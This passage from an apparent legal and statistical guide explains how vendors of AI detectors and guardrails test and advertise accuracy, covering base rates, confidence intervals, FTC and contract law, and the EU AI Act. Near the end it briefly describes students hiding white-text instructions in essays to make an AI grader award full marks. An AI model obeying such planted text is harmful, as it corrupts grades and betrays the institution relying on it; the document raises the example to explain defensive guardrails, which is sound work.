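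The next step is to collect items like those that customers will submit. If schools will use the tool on chat messages, the vendor needs chat messages by children of the right ages that were not in the training data. At a base rate of 0.1%, the vendor would have to label about 300,000 randomly chosen messages to find 300 harmful ones. Taking harmful messages from the tool's past alerts would hide the tool's misses, because the tool has already caught every harmful message among them. Reports from counsellors or parents, or searches with unrelated methods, give a fairer sample, though not a perfect one. The vendor can collect harmful and harmless items separately and still measure both error rates correctly, provided each group is representative. Accuracy and the share of correct flags would still need adjusting for the base rate.

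The vendor should then report the false positive rate and the false negative rate from the same test, at the threshold customers will get. If it takes its catch rate from the most sensitive setting and its false positive rate from the least sensitive one, no customer can get both rates at once.

An overall figure can also hide poor results for some groups. The vendor should give separate results for each language it advertises, and for groups whose writing may differ from most of the test data, such as second-language writers or young children.

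The published result should include the test date, the product version and the kind of data used. The vendor should repeat the test after updating the model or changing the threshold. It may have to retest even if the product stays the same, since a detector tested on text from last year's language models may miss text from this year's. Under the Workado order, evidence that was sufficient when the company first made a claim may be too old when the company repeats the claim.

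Finally, as in the earlier guardrail example, a catch rate measured on ordinary inputs can fall when people deliberately try to evade the tool.

### How many items are enough

Suppose a vendor tests a detector on 500 representative items and it classifies 490 correctly. The measured accuracy is 98%, but another 500 items would probably have given a slightly different result. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 such tests. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

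range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.98 and n = 500, this becomes (0.9838 ± 0.0129) ÷ 1.0077, or roughly 96.4% to 98.9%. The test supports "about 98%", and a cautious vendor might advertise "at least 96%". It does not support 99%. "98.3%" would also be suspiciously precise, because a difference of 0.3 points is well within the uncertainty.

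A perfect score needs even more care. Suppose the self-harm tool catches all 300 harmful messages in a test. A tool that misses 1% of harmful messages would still have about a 4.9% chance of doing this (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times), so the result doesn't support a claim that the tool misses nothing. By the usual 95% standard, the test rules out only miss rates above roughly 1%. As a rule of thumb, the highest miss rate still consistent with a perfect test is about 3 divided by the number of harmful items.

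| Harmful items tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Epoch AI found that GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages. That result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, so it supports a claim of "under 1%" for that kind of passage. Supporting a much lower rate, such as the 0.0041% that Pangram reported, would require testing about 73,000 human texts, even if the tool flagged none of them.

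These calculations account only for random sampling error. The Norwegian students tested their model on 3,000 abstracts, enough to measure its accuracy on abstracts to within about half a percentage point. Testing more abstracts would not have given Workado any more support for its claim about marketing copy.

Results for subgroups are usually the least certain, because each result depends only on the test items from that group. If a test includes 50 essays by second-language writers and the detector wrongly flags two, the measured false positive rate is 4%, but the Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 13%. A college could not tell from this whether the error rate for those students was acceptable or far too high, and the vendor would need to test several hundred more of their essays before it could responsibly give a figure.

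## Limiting a claim with disclaimers and contract terms

A short advertising claim usually needs some qualification, even when it rests on a sound test. Vendors qualify their claims in both advertisements and contracts. A disclaimer in an advertisement can change how readers understand the claim. A contract term can limit what the buyer recovers if the claim is wrong, but it does little against a regulator, who is not a party to the contract.

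### When a disclaimer changes the message

The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves, including any disclaimers. In its 1983 statement on deception, it warned that accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Its *.com Disclosures* (2013) tells online advertisers to put a qualification as close as possible to the claim and make it hard to miss on both phones and large screens. Under the same guidance, a disclosure can narrow a claim that would otherwise mislead, but it cannot correct a false one. Many FTC consent orders also require online disclosures to be "unavoidable" and forbid the company from contradicting them elsewhere in the advertisement.

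Some evidence supports this strictness. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company posted cheques for about $3.50 to small businesses and individuals. According to small print on the back, cashing the cheque signed the recipient up for a monthly internet service. About 225,000 recipients cashed one, and fewer than 1% of them ever logged on to the service. A federal appeals court found the mailing deceptive even though the small print was accurate.

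Readers may overlook a qualifier even when it is part of the claim. In 2012 the FTC published a study of a window advertisement that promised energy savings of "up to 47%". Many readers interpreted it much as other readers interpreted a version that promised a flat 47%. Readers could likewise take AWS's "up to 99% accuracy" to mean a flat 99%.

Suppose the vendor of the self-harm tool advertises "99% accurate" and prints "may make mistakes" directly underneath, in type of the same size. The placement is fine, but the disclaimer gives a buyer almost no information about this tool, because it is true of every detector on the market. A head teacher who reads both lines will reasonably conclude that the tool makes about one mistake in a hundred messages, which the headline already implied. If the tool's accuracy on school messages is really 75%, the headline is false and the disclaimer cannot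 correct it. Even if the accuracy is 99%, the head teacher still does not learn that more than nine in ten alerts will be false, or that the tool misses one real case in twenty.

A specific disclaimer can work better than a general one. Workado could have advertised "98.3% accurate on academic abstracts", with the last three words as large as the rest. That would have been close to the truth, but a poor way to sell the tool to marketers. If Workado had instead advertised "98.3% accurate" and added a footnote saying that nobody had tested the tool on marketing copy, the footnote would have hurt the company, because it would have contradicted what the headline implied to readers.

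GPTZero advises customers not to use its results to punish anyone. This advice may well protect students whose colleges follow it, but it does not qualify the 99.9% figure, and a reader could take it as ordinary caution about a nearly perfect tool.

### Rewriting the self-harm claim

Suppose the vendor tested version 4 of the tool in May 2026 on 600 messages with signs of self-harm and 20,000 harmless ones. Pupils aged 11 to 18 had written all of them in English. At the default threshold, the tool caught 570 of the 600 and wrongly flagged 200 of the 20,000. The vendor could replace "99% accurate" with this:

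> In our May 2026 test on 20,600 English messages by pupils aged 11 to 18, version 4 at its default threshold missed 5% of messages with signs of self-harm and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. If one message in 1,000 shows such signs, we expect about 9 in 100 alerts to be correct.

The claim no longer includes the accuracy figure because that figure depends on the mix of messages the vendor chose. The tool scores 98.9% on this test set but would score 97% on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages.

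The last sentence of the new claim is the most important one for a school, which needs it to work out how many staff to set aside to read alerts, even though a marketing department would most want to delete it.

The version and threshold matter because customers may not get the tool that the vendor tested. If the vendor later ships a lower default threshold, the 1% figure will no longer hold. A careful vendor would also allow for chance. With 600 harmful messages, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 3.5% to 7.0%, so the vendor can fairly report that the tool "missed 5%" in the test, but the result doesn't support a promise that it "will miss no more than 5%."

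The whole claim is just over 50 words. If the vendor wants a shorter headline, it could use "Caught 95% of self-harm messages in our May 2026 test" and print the rest immediately below. It should not move the false alarm rate to a linked page, because the headline without that rate is the kind of half-truth the FTC objects to.

### Express warranties and "as is" clauses

A buyer whose tool performs worse than advertised will usually look to the contract. In the United States, the starting point is Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on the sale of goods that every state except Louisiana has adopted. Under section 2-313, a seller creates an express warranty by making a statement of fact or a promise about the goods that becomes part of the "basis of the bargain". A claim such as "catches 95% of self-harm messages" can therefore be a warranty, even if the seller doesn't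 use that word or intend to give one. Mere opinion or praise does not create a warranty, which usually rules out phrases like "industry-leading protection".

Courts disagree about how much the buyer must have relied on the seller's statement. The official comments to the UCC suggest that the buyer need not prove particular reliance, but a school that never saw the vendor's website would struggle to argue that the accuracy figure on it was part of the deal.

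Most software vendors supply their products "as is". Under section 2-316, these words remove the implied warranties, which are promises the law adds to a sale automatically. The main ones are that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose and, if the seller knows the buyer has a special purpose and is relying on the seller's judgment, for that purpose too. "As is" does not by itself remove an express warranty. If one part of a contract creates an express warranty and another denies it, section 2-316 requires courts to read the two as consistent if they reasonably can. If they cannot, the denial has no effect. A vendor that writes "catches 95%" on page 2 of the contract and "no warranties, express or implied" on page 9 is probably still bound by the 95% claim.

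The 95% figure usually appears on the website or in a sales presentation rather than in the contract, and the contract contains a merger clause, which states that the written document is the entire agreement. Under section 2-202, a court that accepts the document as complete will not let the buyer add a promise from outside it. A figure that could bind the vendor if it were in the contract can therefore have almost no legal weight on a website. A buyer who cares about the number should ask the vendor to attach the test report to the contract and to include the threshold, a right to repeat the test and a remedy if the result is worse.

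Article 2 covers goods, and it is also unclear whether most of these products qualify. Courts have often treated packaged software as goods, but a guardrail that runs on the vendor's servers looks more like a service. Services are governed by judge-made contract law, which still lets a buyer enforce an express promise but provides fewer implied ones.

### Clauses denying reliance, and liability caps

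A buyer who cannot prove a broken promise may instead sue for fraud, claiming that the vendor lied to win the sale. The buyer must have relied on the lie, so some vendors include a clause in which the buyer agrees that it relied on nothing outside the contract. American states treat these clauses differently. In *Danann Realty v. Harris* (1959), New York's highest court let a specifically worded clause defeat a fraud claim. Delaware's Court of Chancery took a similar view of deals between sophisticated parties in *ABRY Partners v. F&W Acquisition* (2006), but would not let a seller escape liability for deliberate lies in the contract itself. A California statute voids contract terms that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud. A no-reliance clause has no effect on the FTC, which does not have to prove that any customer relied on the vendor's claim.

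Liability caps often matter more than any of this. A typical cap limits the vendor's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a school district pays $20,000 a year for the self-harm tool and cuts back its own checks because of the 95% figure. It then finds that the tool catches only 60% of cases and pays people $150,000 to re-read old messages. Even if the district proves a breach of warranty, it recovers at most $20,000.

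Section 2-719 of the UCC allows a contract to limit the buyer's remedies, with exceptions. A court can disregard a limited remedy that "fails of its essential purpose", for instance when a seller promises only to repair a product and then never manages to. It can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable (grossly unfair) exclusion of knock-on losses. The UCC presumes an exclusion is unconscionable when it covers injuries to people from consumer goods, but not when the loss is commercial, so a school district or company would seldom succeed on that ground.

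### European and British limits on contract terms

European consumers have much stronger protection. Under Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. Directive (EU) 2019/770 on digital content adds that a product must have the qualities consumers can reasonably expect, given what the seller and others in the supply chain said publicly in advertising. A parent who buys a guardrail for the family's chatbot can therefore rely on a 99% figure advertised on the product's website, even if the contract never mentions it.

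A trader can depart from those expectations only if it tells the consumer specifically, before the sale, that a particular characteristic falls short, and the consumer accepts this expressly and separately from the other terms. A warning that the product "may make mistakes", in a document that the parent accepts with one click, would meet neither requirement. A checkbox reading "I understand that this filter also blocks about a fifth of ordinary homework questions" might meet both, though it would presumably reduce the vendor's sales.

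In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to match its description and be of satisfactory quality, and traders cannot use contract terms to exclude these requirements.

British law also gives business buyers some protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that limits its liability in its standard terms must show that the limit is reasonable, and it cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. St Albans council relied on the Act after ICL, a computer company, supplied software that overstated the number of taxpayers, which led the council to set its local tax too low. The courts found ICL's £100,000 cap on liability unreasonable, partly because the company had £50 million of insurance. The Misrepresentation Act 1967 applies the same reasonableness test to terms that exclude liability for false statements. In *First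 Tower Trustees v CDS* (2018), the Court of Appeal applied the test to a clause stating that one party had not relied on the other's statements.

These protections often don't apply when the vendor is American, because its standard terms may choose the law of a US state, and the 1977 Act exempts some international contracts. In the EU, protection for business buyers depends mostly on national law. German courts, for example, review standard terms between companies for fairness. EU law also prevents a vendor from using a contract to exclude liability to people injured by a defective product.

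### Vendors' terms beside their marketing

AWS advertises its guardrail with figures of up to 99% and 88%. Its standard customer agreement has long provided its services "as is" and capped liability at 12 months' fees for the service concerned. Its terms for AI services have also stated that output is probabilistic and that customers should evaluate its accuracy, using human review where appropriate. These terms don't contradict the advertised figures, but a customer who found the guardrail catching 70% of harmful images would have trouble enforcing the 88% as a contractual promise, and would recover little even if it succeeded.

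Microsoft's marketing and terms are more consistent with each other, because it declines to advertise a general accuracy figure. Its standard customer agreement has warranted that online services will meet their service-level agreement, which is mainly a promise about uptime. A moderation tool could meet that warranty all year while missing every harmful item. Microsoft has also generally capped its liability at 12 months' payments.

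The sellers of AI assistants publish blunter warnings, several of which the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) collected in comments to the FTC. OpenAI's terms of use warn that outputs "may not always be accurate". Anthropic's consumer terms add that outputs may contain material inaccuracies even when they look accurate, and tell users not to rely on them without independent confirmation. A user who followed these terms would check every answer, but companies do not advertise chatbots as needing such checks. Anthropic's website, for example, has described its assistant Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

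A vendor whose contract promises less than its marketing is not necessarily being dishonest. It cannot know how each customer will use the tool, and a small company that accepted unlimited liability for every missed message would soon go out of business. Liability caps also keep prices down, but they leave the buyer with most of the risk that the advertised figure is wrong, even though the vendor can check it much more easily.

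### Clauses that forbid publishing test results

Some software contracts also forbid customers from publishing test results. Programmers call these terms "DeWitt clauses" after David DeWitt, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist who published speed tests of database software in 1983. Oracle's product did badly in the tests, and Oracle responded by banning its customers from publishing such results without permission. Other database companies copied the ban.

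The best-known court case about such a clause involved security software, an early kind of safety product. Network Associates, which made the antivirus program McAfee VirusScan, told customers they could not publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. After a magazine printed an unfavourable review of the company's firewall, Network Associates demanded a retraction. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state judge prohibited the company from using the wording. The judge found it deceptive because the company had presented the ban as one of several "rules and regulations", which might make customers think the ban was based on a law. The judge did not decide whether a plainly worded ban would be valid.

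In the US, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop individuals from reviewing what they buy, with exceptions for things like trade secrets. The Act refers to contracts imposed on an "individual", so a school or a bank probably cannot use it. A business customer that agreed not to publish its test results would have to argue that the ban was unconscionable or against public policy, and few courts have ruled on such arguments. In the EU, Directive 2009/24/EC gives anyone entitled to use a copy of a program the right to observe, study and test how it works, and voids contract terms that remove this right. But the Directive does not mention publishing the results, and it may not cover customers of a hosted guardrail, who never receive a copy.

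Vendors have good reasons to want some control over the test results customers publish. A customer may test an old version or choose a bad threshold and then blame the product. Attackers can also use a published list of prompts that get past a guardrail. AWS has addressed the first problem in its service terms, which have allowed customers to publish benchmarks if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test and let AWS test the customers' own products in return. A vendor could address the second by asking customers to publish the error rates but withhold the prompts.

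Under a complete ban on publishing test results, each customer has to run its own test to check the vendor's figure. A random-sample test of the self-harm tool requires labeling 300,000 messages. If 50 school districts each ran one, they would label 15 million messages to learn roughly what they could all have learned from a single public test. Most will skip the test and rely on the vendor's figure.

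A clause that requires the vendor's permission to publish test results may distort the public record even more than a ban, because the vendor can approve the favorable results and refuse the others. Suppose ten customers test the same tool and measure miss rates between 3% and 8%. If the vendor approves only the three best results, outsiders will see three excellent independent results and none of the weaker ones. The clause doesn't bind researchers who obtain a product without accepting its terms, but many business tools are available only to customers who have signed a contract.

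### The FTC's proposal on steered answers

The FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026, published on a 2–0 vote, concerns companies that steer an AI system's answers without telling users (FTC, 2026). Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that this is a change from the agency's earlier AI cases, which were mostly about exaggerated claims about capabilities. President Trump had ordered the FTC to issue such a statement in December 2025, as part of an effort to limit state AI laws.

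The FTC argues that AI companies have marketed their systems, expressly or by implication, as giving the best output the technology allows. It says users believe this and accept more than 90% of answers without checking them. In the FTC's view, a company that designs its system to serve some other goal without telling users therefore misleads them about something that matters to them. The FTC's main example is a developer who trains a model to "correct" factual answers for what the developer regards as historical injustices.

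The company's motive makes no difference, even if it is trying to obey a state law. The FTC cites Colorado's revised AI law, which takes effect in January 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. The agency fears that developers will distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for discrimination. It also says that federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers.

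A company can limit an accuracy claim through disclosure, but the FTC sets a strict standard. The company must make clear that it prioritizes objectives other than those users asked for or would expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) explains that a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough, and that a single notice may also fall short if later marketing obscures it. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that the notice must be more visible and persistent the further the system departs from what users would assume. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC gives little guidance on which wording would meet its standard.

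This matters for guardrails because their purpose is to change a model's answers. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC has no objection to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) describes the exemption for illegal content as covering speech that the First Amendment does not protect. On that reading, the exemption leaves out much of what guardrails filter, because most hate speech and most discussion of suicide are lawful in the United States.

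For lawful content, the outcome would depend largely on what users expect and can see. If a bank's assistant replies that it cannot give investment advice, the customer knows the answer is missing and can ask elsewhere. A guardrail that silently deletes a correct but sensitive statistic and presents the rest of the answer as complete comes much closer to the FTC's example. The bank could reduce the risk with a permanent notice beside the chat window, such as "This assistant removes personal details and some sensitive topics, so answers may be incomplete." Putting the same words only in the terms of service would probably not be enough.

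It is less clear who would have to provide the notice. The guardrail's vendor supplies the filter, but its customer chooses the policies and deals with the public. Arnold & Porter expect the risk to extend to businesses that build on other companies' models or fine-tune them, even if they have little control over the underlying system. A vendor would be wise to tell its customers exactly what its default settings remove, so that they can disclose it.

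The proposal could also affect detectors. If a vendor raises the threshold for flagging essays by second-language writers, the tool will wrongly flag fewer of them but miss more of the AI-written essays in that group. The FTC mentions "so-called 'equity'" as an objective that companies might secretly put ahead of accuracy, and an unsympathetic official might see the adjustment as an example of this. ZwillGen would answer that a tool that performs worse for one group is malfunctioning for that group, and that fixing it improves accuracy. The vendor can avoid the argument by publishing both error rates for second-language writers and explaining the adjustment.

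### Objections to the proposal

Critics from quite different political traditions asked the FTC to withdraw or rewrite the draft, and many doubt that AI companies ever made the promise it relies on. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), from a free-market think tank, argues that lines such as OpenAI "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable" are aspirations that nobody could prove false. It also traces the 90% figure to a report by Anthropic that 8.7% of users check facts that matter. This is evidence that most people don't check, but it doesn't explain why. They may trust the system's design or simply be busy.

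In their jointly filed *Comments* (2026), the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the FTC itself quotes xAI promoting its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered" and Anthropic promoting Claude as safe and accurate. The two companies make different promises, so the FTC can hardly say that consumers expect the same thing from every system.

Citing the companies' terms, ICLE argues that a company that expressly warns users about errors has not promised them accuracy, so the FTC may have no false statement to challenge. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, likewise argue that most language models already carry disclosures. This argument is somewhat persuasive when the claim is a vague slogan, but much less so when it is a number, because a warning in the terms does not change what a reader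 takes from "99% accurate" on the homepage. ICLE accepts that the FTC may act against false factual claims in advertising.

Another objection is that there is no neutral answer for a company to steer away from. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century and got three different lists, none of them wrong. Developers make choices at every stage of training, and a raw model without those choices would be neither accurate nor very useful. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF agree about language models, but they say accuracy is easy to understand for classifiers with labelled data and a clear right answer. Most detectors are classifiers of that kind, although people will sometimes disagree about the right label. A chatbot's developer can therefore rely on this objection far more than a company selling a detector can.

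The constitutional objection is the most serious. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that it was not the government's job to decide the right balance of private expression. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC cannot police claims of objectivity without deciding what is objective. They recall that in 2004 the agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced", because the agency could not do so without evaluating the news. Purnell and Thierer support the FTC's criticism of the growing patchwork of state AI laws, but warn that future administrations would use the same power against views they dislike.

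The critics also don't think disclosure solves the problem. The government can require companies to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a product. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that a company's statement that it puts ideology before accuracy is neither, and that the FTC would be forcing companies to condemn themselves. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is strong in a case like Workado's, where a test can show that a number is false, but weak where a court would first have to decide which account of a historical injustice is correct.

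There is little dispute about error rates. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite the Workado case as an example of what the FTC should be doing, and Sayyed (2026) agrees that AI products are not exempt from section 5. ZwillGen thinks the existing requirement to hold evidence for a claim is enough. The three advocacy groups would go somewhat further and consider mandatory disclosure of plain facts, such as the written instructions a developer gives its model. They think that current benchmarks are too flawed for mandatory reporting, but that companies could already use them to support voluntary claims.

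The FTC had not published a final version of the statement by 31 August 2026, a month after the comment period closed, and the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls a policy statement the least binding form of agency guidance, so even with a final version, the FTC would have to persuade a judge that a hidden filter had deceived somebody.

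## Deciding whether the EU AI Act requires a declared accuracy level

Advertising and contract law mostly apply once a vendor makes a claim, so a vendor can avoid much of the risk by publishing no figures. The EU AI Act, however, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to measure their systems' accuracy and report it to the people who use them. High-risk systems are those in classes that EU lawmakers thought could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, as distinct from the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its work.

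Most AI safety products are probably not high-risk under the Act. Software that watches students for cheating in an exam is high-risk, but the self-harm tool from the earlier examples seems not to be, even though its mistakes could lead to a child's death.

### What a high-risk provider must declare

Under Article 15 of the Act, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout its life. The provider must declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the accuracy deployers can expect and the foreseeable circumstances that might change it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people, such as second-language writers.

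The provider also keeps a technical file for the authorities. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that under Annex IV this file must list the metrics, justify them for the system, and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups.

None of these provisions requires a false positive or false negative rate. Because the Act uses "accuracy" in its broader sense, the provider picks the metrics. A provider that declared only the share of correct answers would have trouble justifying that choice if its product detects a rare event.

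For many high-risk uses the declaration will be public, because providers must register these systems in an EU database and upload the instructions for use, with exceptions mainly for biometrics, policing and migration. A student accused of cheating could look up the declared accuracy of the software that flagged them. Workado's customers have no comparable right to see its test records.

### The questions in order

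A provider can work out whether it has to declare anything by asking:

1. Is the product an AI system at all?
2. What is it for, judging by everything the provider has written about it?
3. Is it a regulated product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and does that product need an independent check before sale?
4. If not, does its purpose match one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act?
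5. If it does match, does an exemption apply?
6. Was the product already on the market when the rules began to apply?

The product is high-risk if the answer to question 3 is yes, or if it matches a use in Annex III and no exemption applies.

The main guide to these questions is the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which the European Commission published for comment on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

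The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction or a decision. Almost any guardrail, detector or moderation tool built on a trained model meets this definition, but a fixed list of banned words probably does not.

### When a guardrail is a safety component

The EU's legal term "safety component" doesn't cover every guardrail, and lawmakers narrowed it in July 2026 because they thought the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure may endanger them.

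A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to take an overdose fits this definition, which covers components of AI systems as well as of physical products. But the filter is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the product it belongs to is covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts, and must undergo a third-party conformity assessment (an independent check before sale). Those laws do not cover an ordinary chatbot. If a company built the same chatbot and filter into a medical device that advises patients, the filter could well be high-risk.

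Even then, Article 15 does not always apply directly. Cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery are in a separate part of Annex I, and their accuracy requirements will come through each sector's own law. For the other products, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where the sector's law already gives equivalent protection.

A component can also qualify as a safety component without being intended for safety. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently. Efficiency is not a safety purpose, but the software is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. The Commission counts false positives and false negatives as failures, so a guardrail sold only to keep a medical device's chatbot polite and on topic may be a safety component if it wrongly deletes a warning about a dangerous drug interaction.

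Many guardrails deal with harm that is not physical. In its guidance on regulated products, the European Commission counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health, but not damage to reputation or purely financial loss. A filter against encouragement to self-harm could therefore be a safety component, while a filter against defamation or scams could not, unless its failure also endangered people or property. For critical infrastructure such as power and water supply, the Commission defines safety components more narrowly, excluding those that prevent only non-physical harm or only damage caused by third parties. It does not say whether these limits also apply to regulated products such as a toy that talks to children.

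### The uses listed in Annex III

A product that is outside Article 6(1) can still be high-risk because of its use. Annex III covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, but only specific uses within each. The Commission's draft deals with several kinds of safety product:

| Product and use | High-risk in the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation tool that scans posts for illegal content | Not as biometric categorisation | It does not sort people by their biometric data |
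| Age estimation from faces or typing patterns | Not as biometric categorisation | Age is not a specially protected trait in EU data protection law |
| School system that watches for bullying in corridors | Not as exam monitoring | It does not monitor tests |
| Software that watches for cheating during an exam | Yes | Annex III lists this use |
| Plagiarism check on homework | Not as exam monitoring | Nobody supervises the work |
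| Deepfake detector that police use on evidence | Yes | It evaluates whether evidence is reliable |
| Cameras that protect a power station's perimeter | Yes, if the state has designated the operator as critical | They directly protect the infrastructure |

In the first two answers, the Commission says only that these tools do not fall under biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by physical or behavioural traits such as their face or gait. A moderation tool could still be high-risk under another heading. For example, similar software would be high-risk if police used it to profile people from their posts during a criminal investigation.

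The self-harm tool is closest to the bullying monitor. It reads typed messages, which the Commission does not regard as biometric data, so inferring distress from them is not "emotion recognition" under the Act. If the tool analysed pupils' voices or typing rhythm, it would be emotion recognition. The Act bans this in schools except for medical or safety reasons, and treats it as high-risk where it is allowed. The tool might also count as a medical device if the vendor marketed it as diagnosing or predicting an illness. Without such features or claims, the vendor probably does not have to declare any error rate under the Act.

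Weapons scanners like Evolv's are probably outside the biometric category too, because they detect objects. The Commission gives the similar example of a system that detects suspicious objects at stations and airports.

The Act's classes depend on what a tool is for, and only loosely on how much damage its errors do. A newspaper and a police force could use the same deepfake detector with the same error rates, but only the version sold for police evidence would need a declared accuracy level. That requirement makes sense because a forged video can send someone to prison. It is harder to justify exempting an age checker that lets a 12-year-old into a gambling site.

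### AI-text detectors and cheating in tests

The part of the draft on education does not mention AI-text detectors, although colleges are among their main customers. Readers have to infer how the Act treats these detectors from what the Commission says about similar tools.

Annex III covers systems that monitor and detect prohibited behaviour "during tests". The Commission counts plagiarism as prohibited behaviour, but says the test must be controlled, such as a written exam or a supervised online one. It excludes software that checks essays and homework for plagiarism, because nobody supervises students while they write them. An AI-text detector that checks coursework does nearly the same job, so it is probably excluded too. The same detector would probably be covered if it were built into the software for a supervised online exam. A 24-hour take-home exam is harder to classify, because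 it counts towards a final grade but nobody watches the students.

A student might instead point out that Annex III also lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes, and that the Commission includes those that help to determine a final grade. If a college automatically lowers the mark of any essay that the detector flags, the detector arguably takes part in the grading. The vendor would reply that the detector estimates who wrote the essay and doesn't assess what the student has learned. The vendor's reading fits the draft better, but it has the odd effect of giving the college a declared accuracy figure only for exams, even though a false accusation over coursework can damage a student as much as one over an exam.

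### Exemptions and human review

A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it performs only a minor task. Article 6(3) exempts narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improvements to work a person has already completed, and checks for unusual patterns in past decisions. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour or performance. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

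Vendors such as GoGuardian often stress that a person makes the final decision. The Commission considers that human involvement does not change what a system is for, so a vendor cannot leave the high-risk class just by telling customers to review every flag.

One of the Commission's examples weakens this position. During an online test, a supervisor suspects a student of cheating because the student keeps looking away from the screen, and asks an AI system to confirm it. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt this system because it improves a completed human activity. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statements that the exemptions are narrow and that an exempt system must not materially influence a decision. Such a report could easily persuade a supervisor who had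 only a vague suspicion. If the example stays in the final guidelines, vendors will have a reason to sell exam software as a second opinion, without declaring its accuracy.

### Why terms of service alone may not be enough

A vendor often can't avoid the requirement to declare an accuracy level by writing "not for use in exams" in its terms of service. Under the Act, a product's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation together. The European Commission says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms is not enough if the provider's examples or general presentation promote those uses.

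Suppose a detector's homepage shows students in an exam hall and quotes a university examiner, while clause 14 of the terms prohibits use in exams. The detector would still be high-risk. To avoid that classification, the vendor would have to clearly exclude exams in all its materials and stop using the photograph. The FTC treats a disclaimer that contradicts a headline in much the same way.

Saying little about intended uses is risky too. If a provider presents a system as suitable for many purposes and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed, multi-purpose systems, and warns that the standard may be demanding. For example, the Commission could treat screening job applicants as an intended use of a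 general-purpose guardrail marketed "for any industry" if customers can readily use it that way.

A consistent exclusion helps the vendor because it shifts responsibility to a customer who ignores it. If a vendor clearly limits a detector to coursework and a university uses it to monitor exams, the university changes the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The university would then have to test the detector and declare its accuracy. The vendor would normally have to help by sharing documentation and known failures, but not if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system.

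### Guardrails inside high-risk systems

A guardrail that is not high-risk by itself may become part of a high-risk system. Suppose a company sells software that grades exam essays, which is a high-risk use. Some students hide instructions in their essays, such as an order in white text to award full marks. The company buys a guardrail from another vendor to block those essays before the software grades them.

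The Commission would treat the guardrail and the grader as a single system, because together they influence each student's grade. Suppose the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of 20,000 honest essays, and the grader marks 95% of the rest correctly. The combined system marks 18,810 essays correctly, or about 94%, and 200 students get no mark until a person steps in. A declared accuracy of 95% would describe only the grader. A guardrail on the company's separate help-desk chatbot would not be part of this system, because it contributes nothing to the grades.

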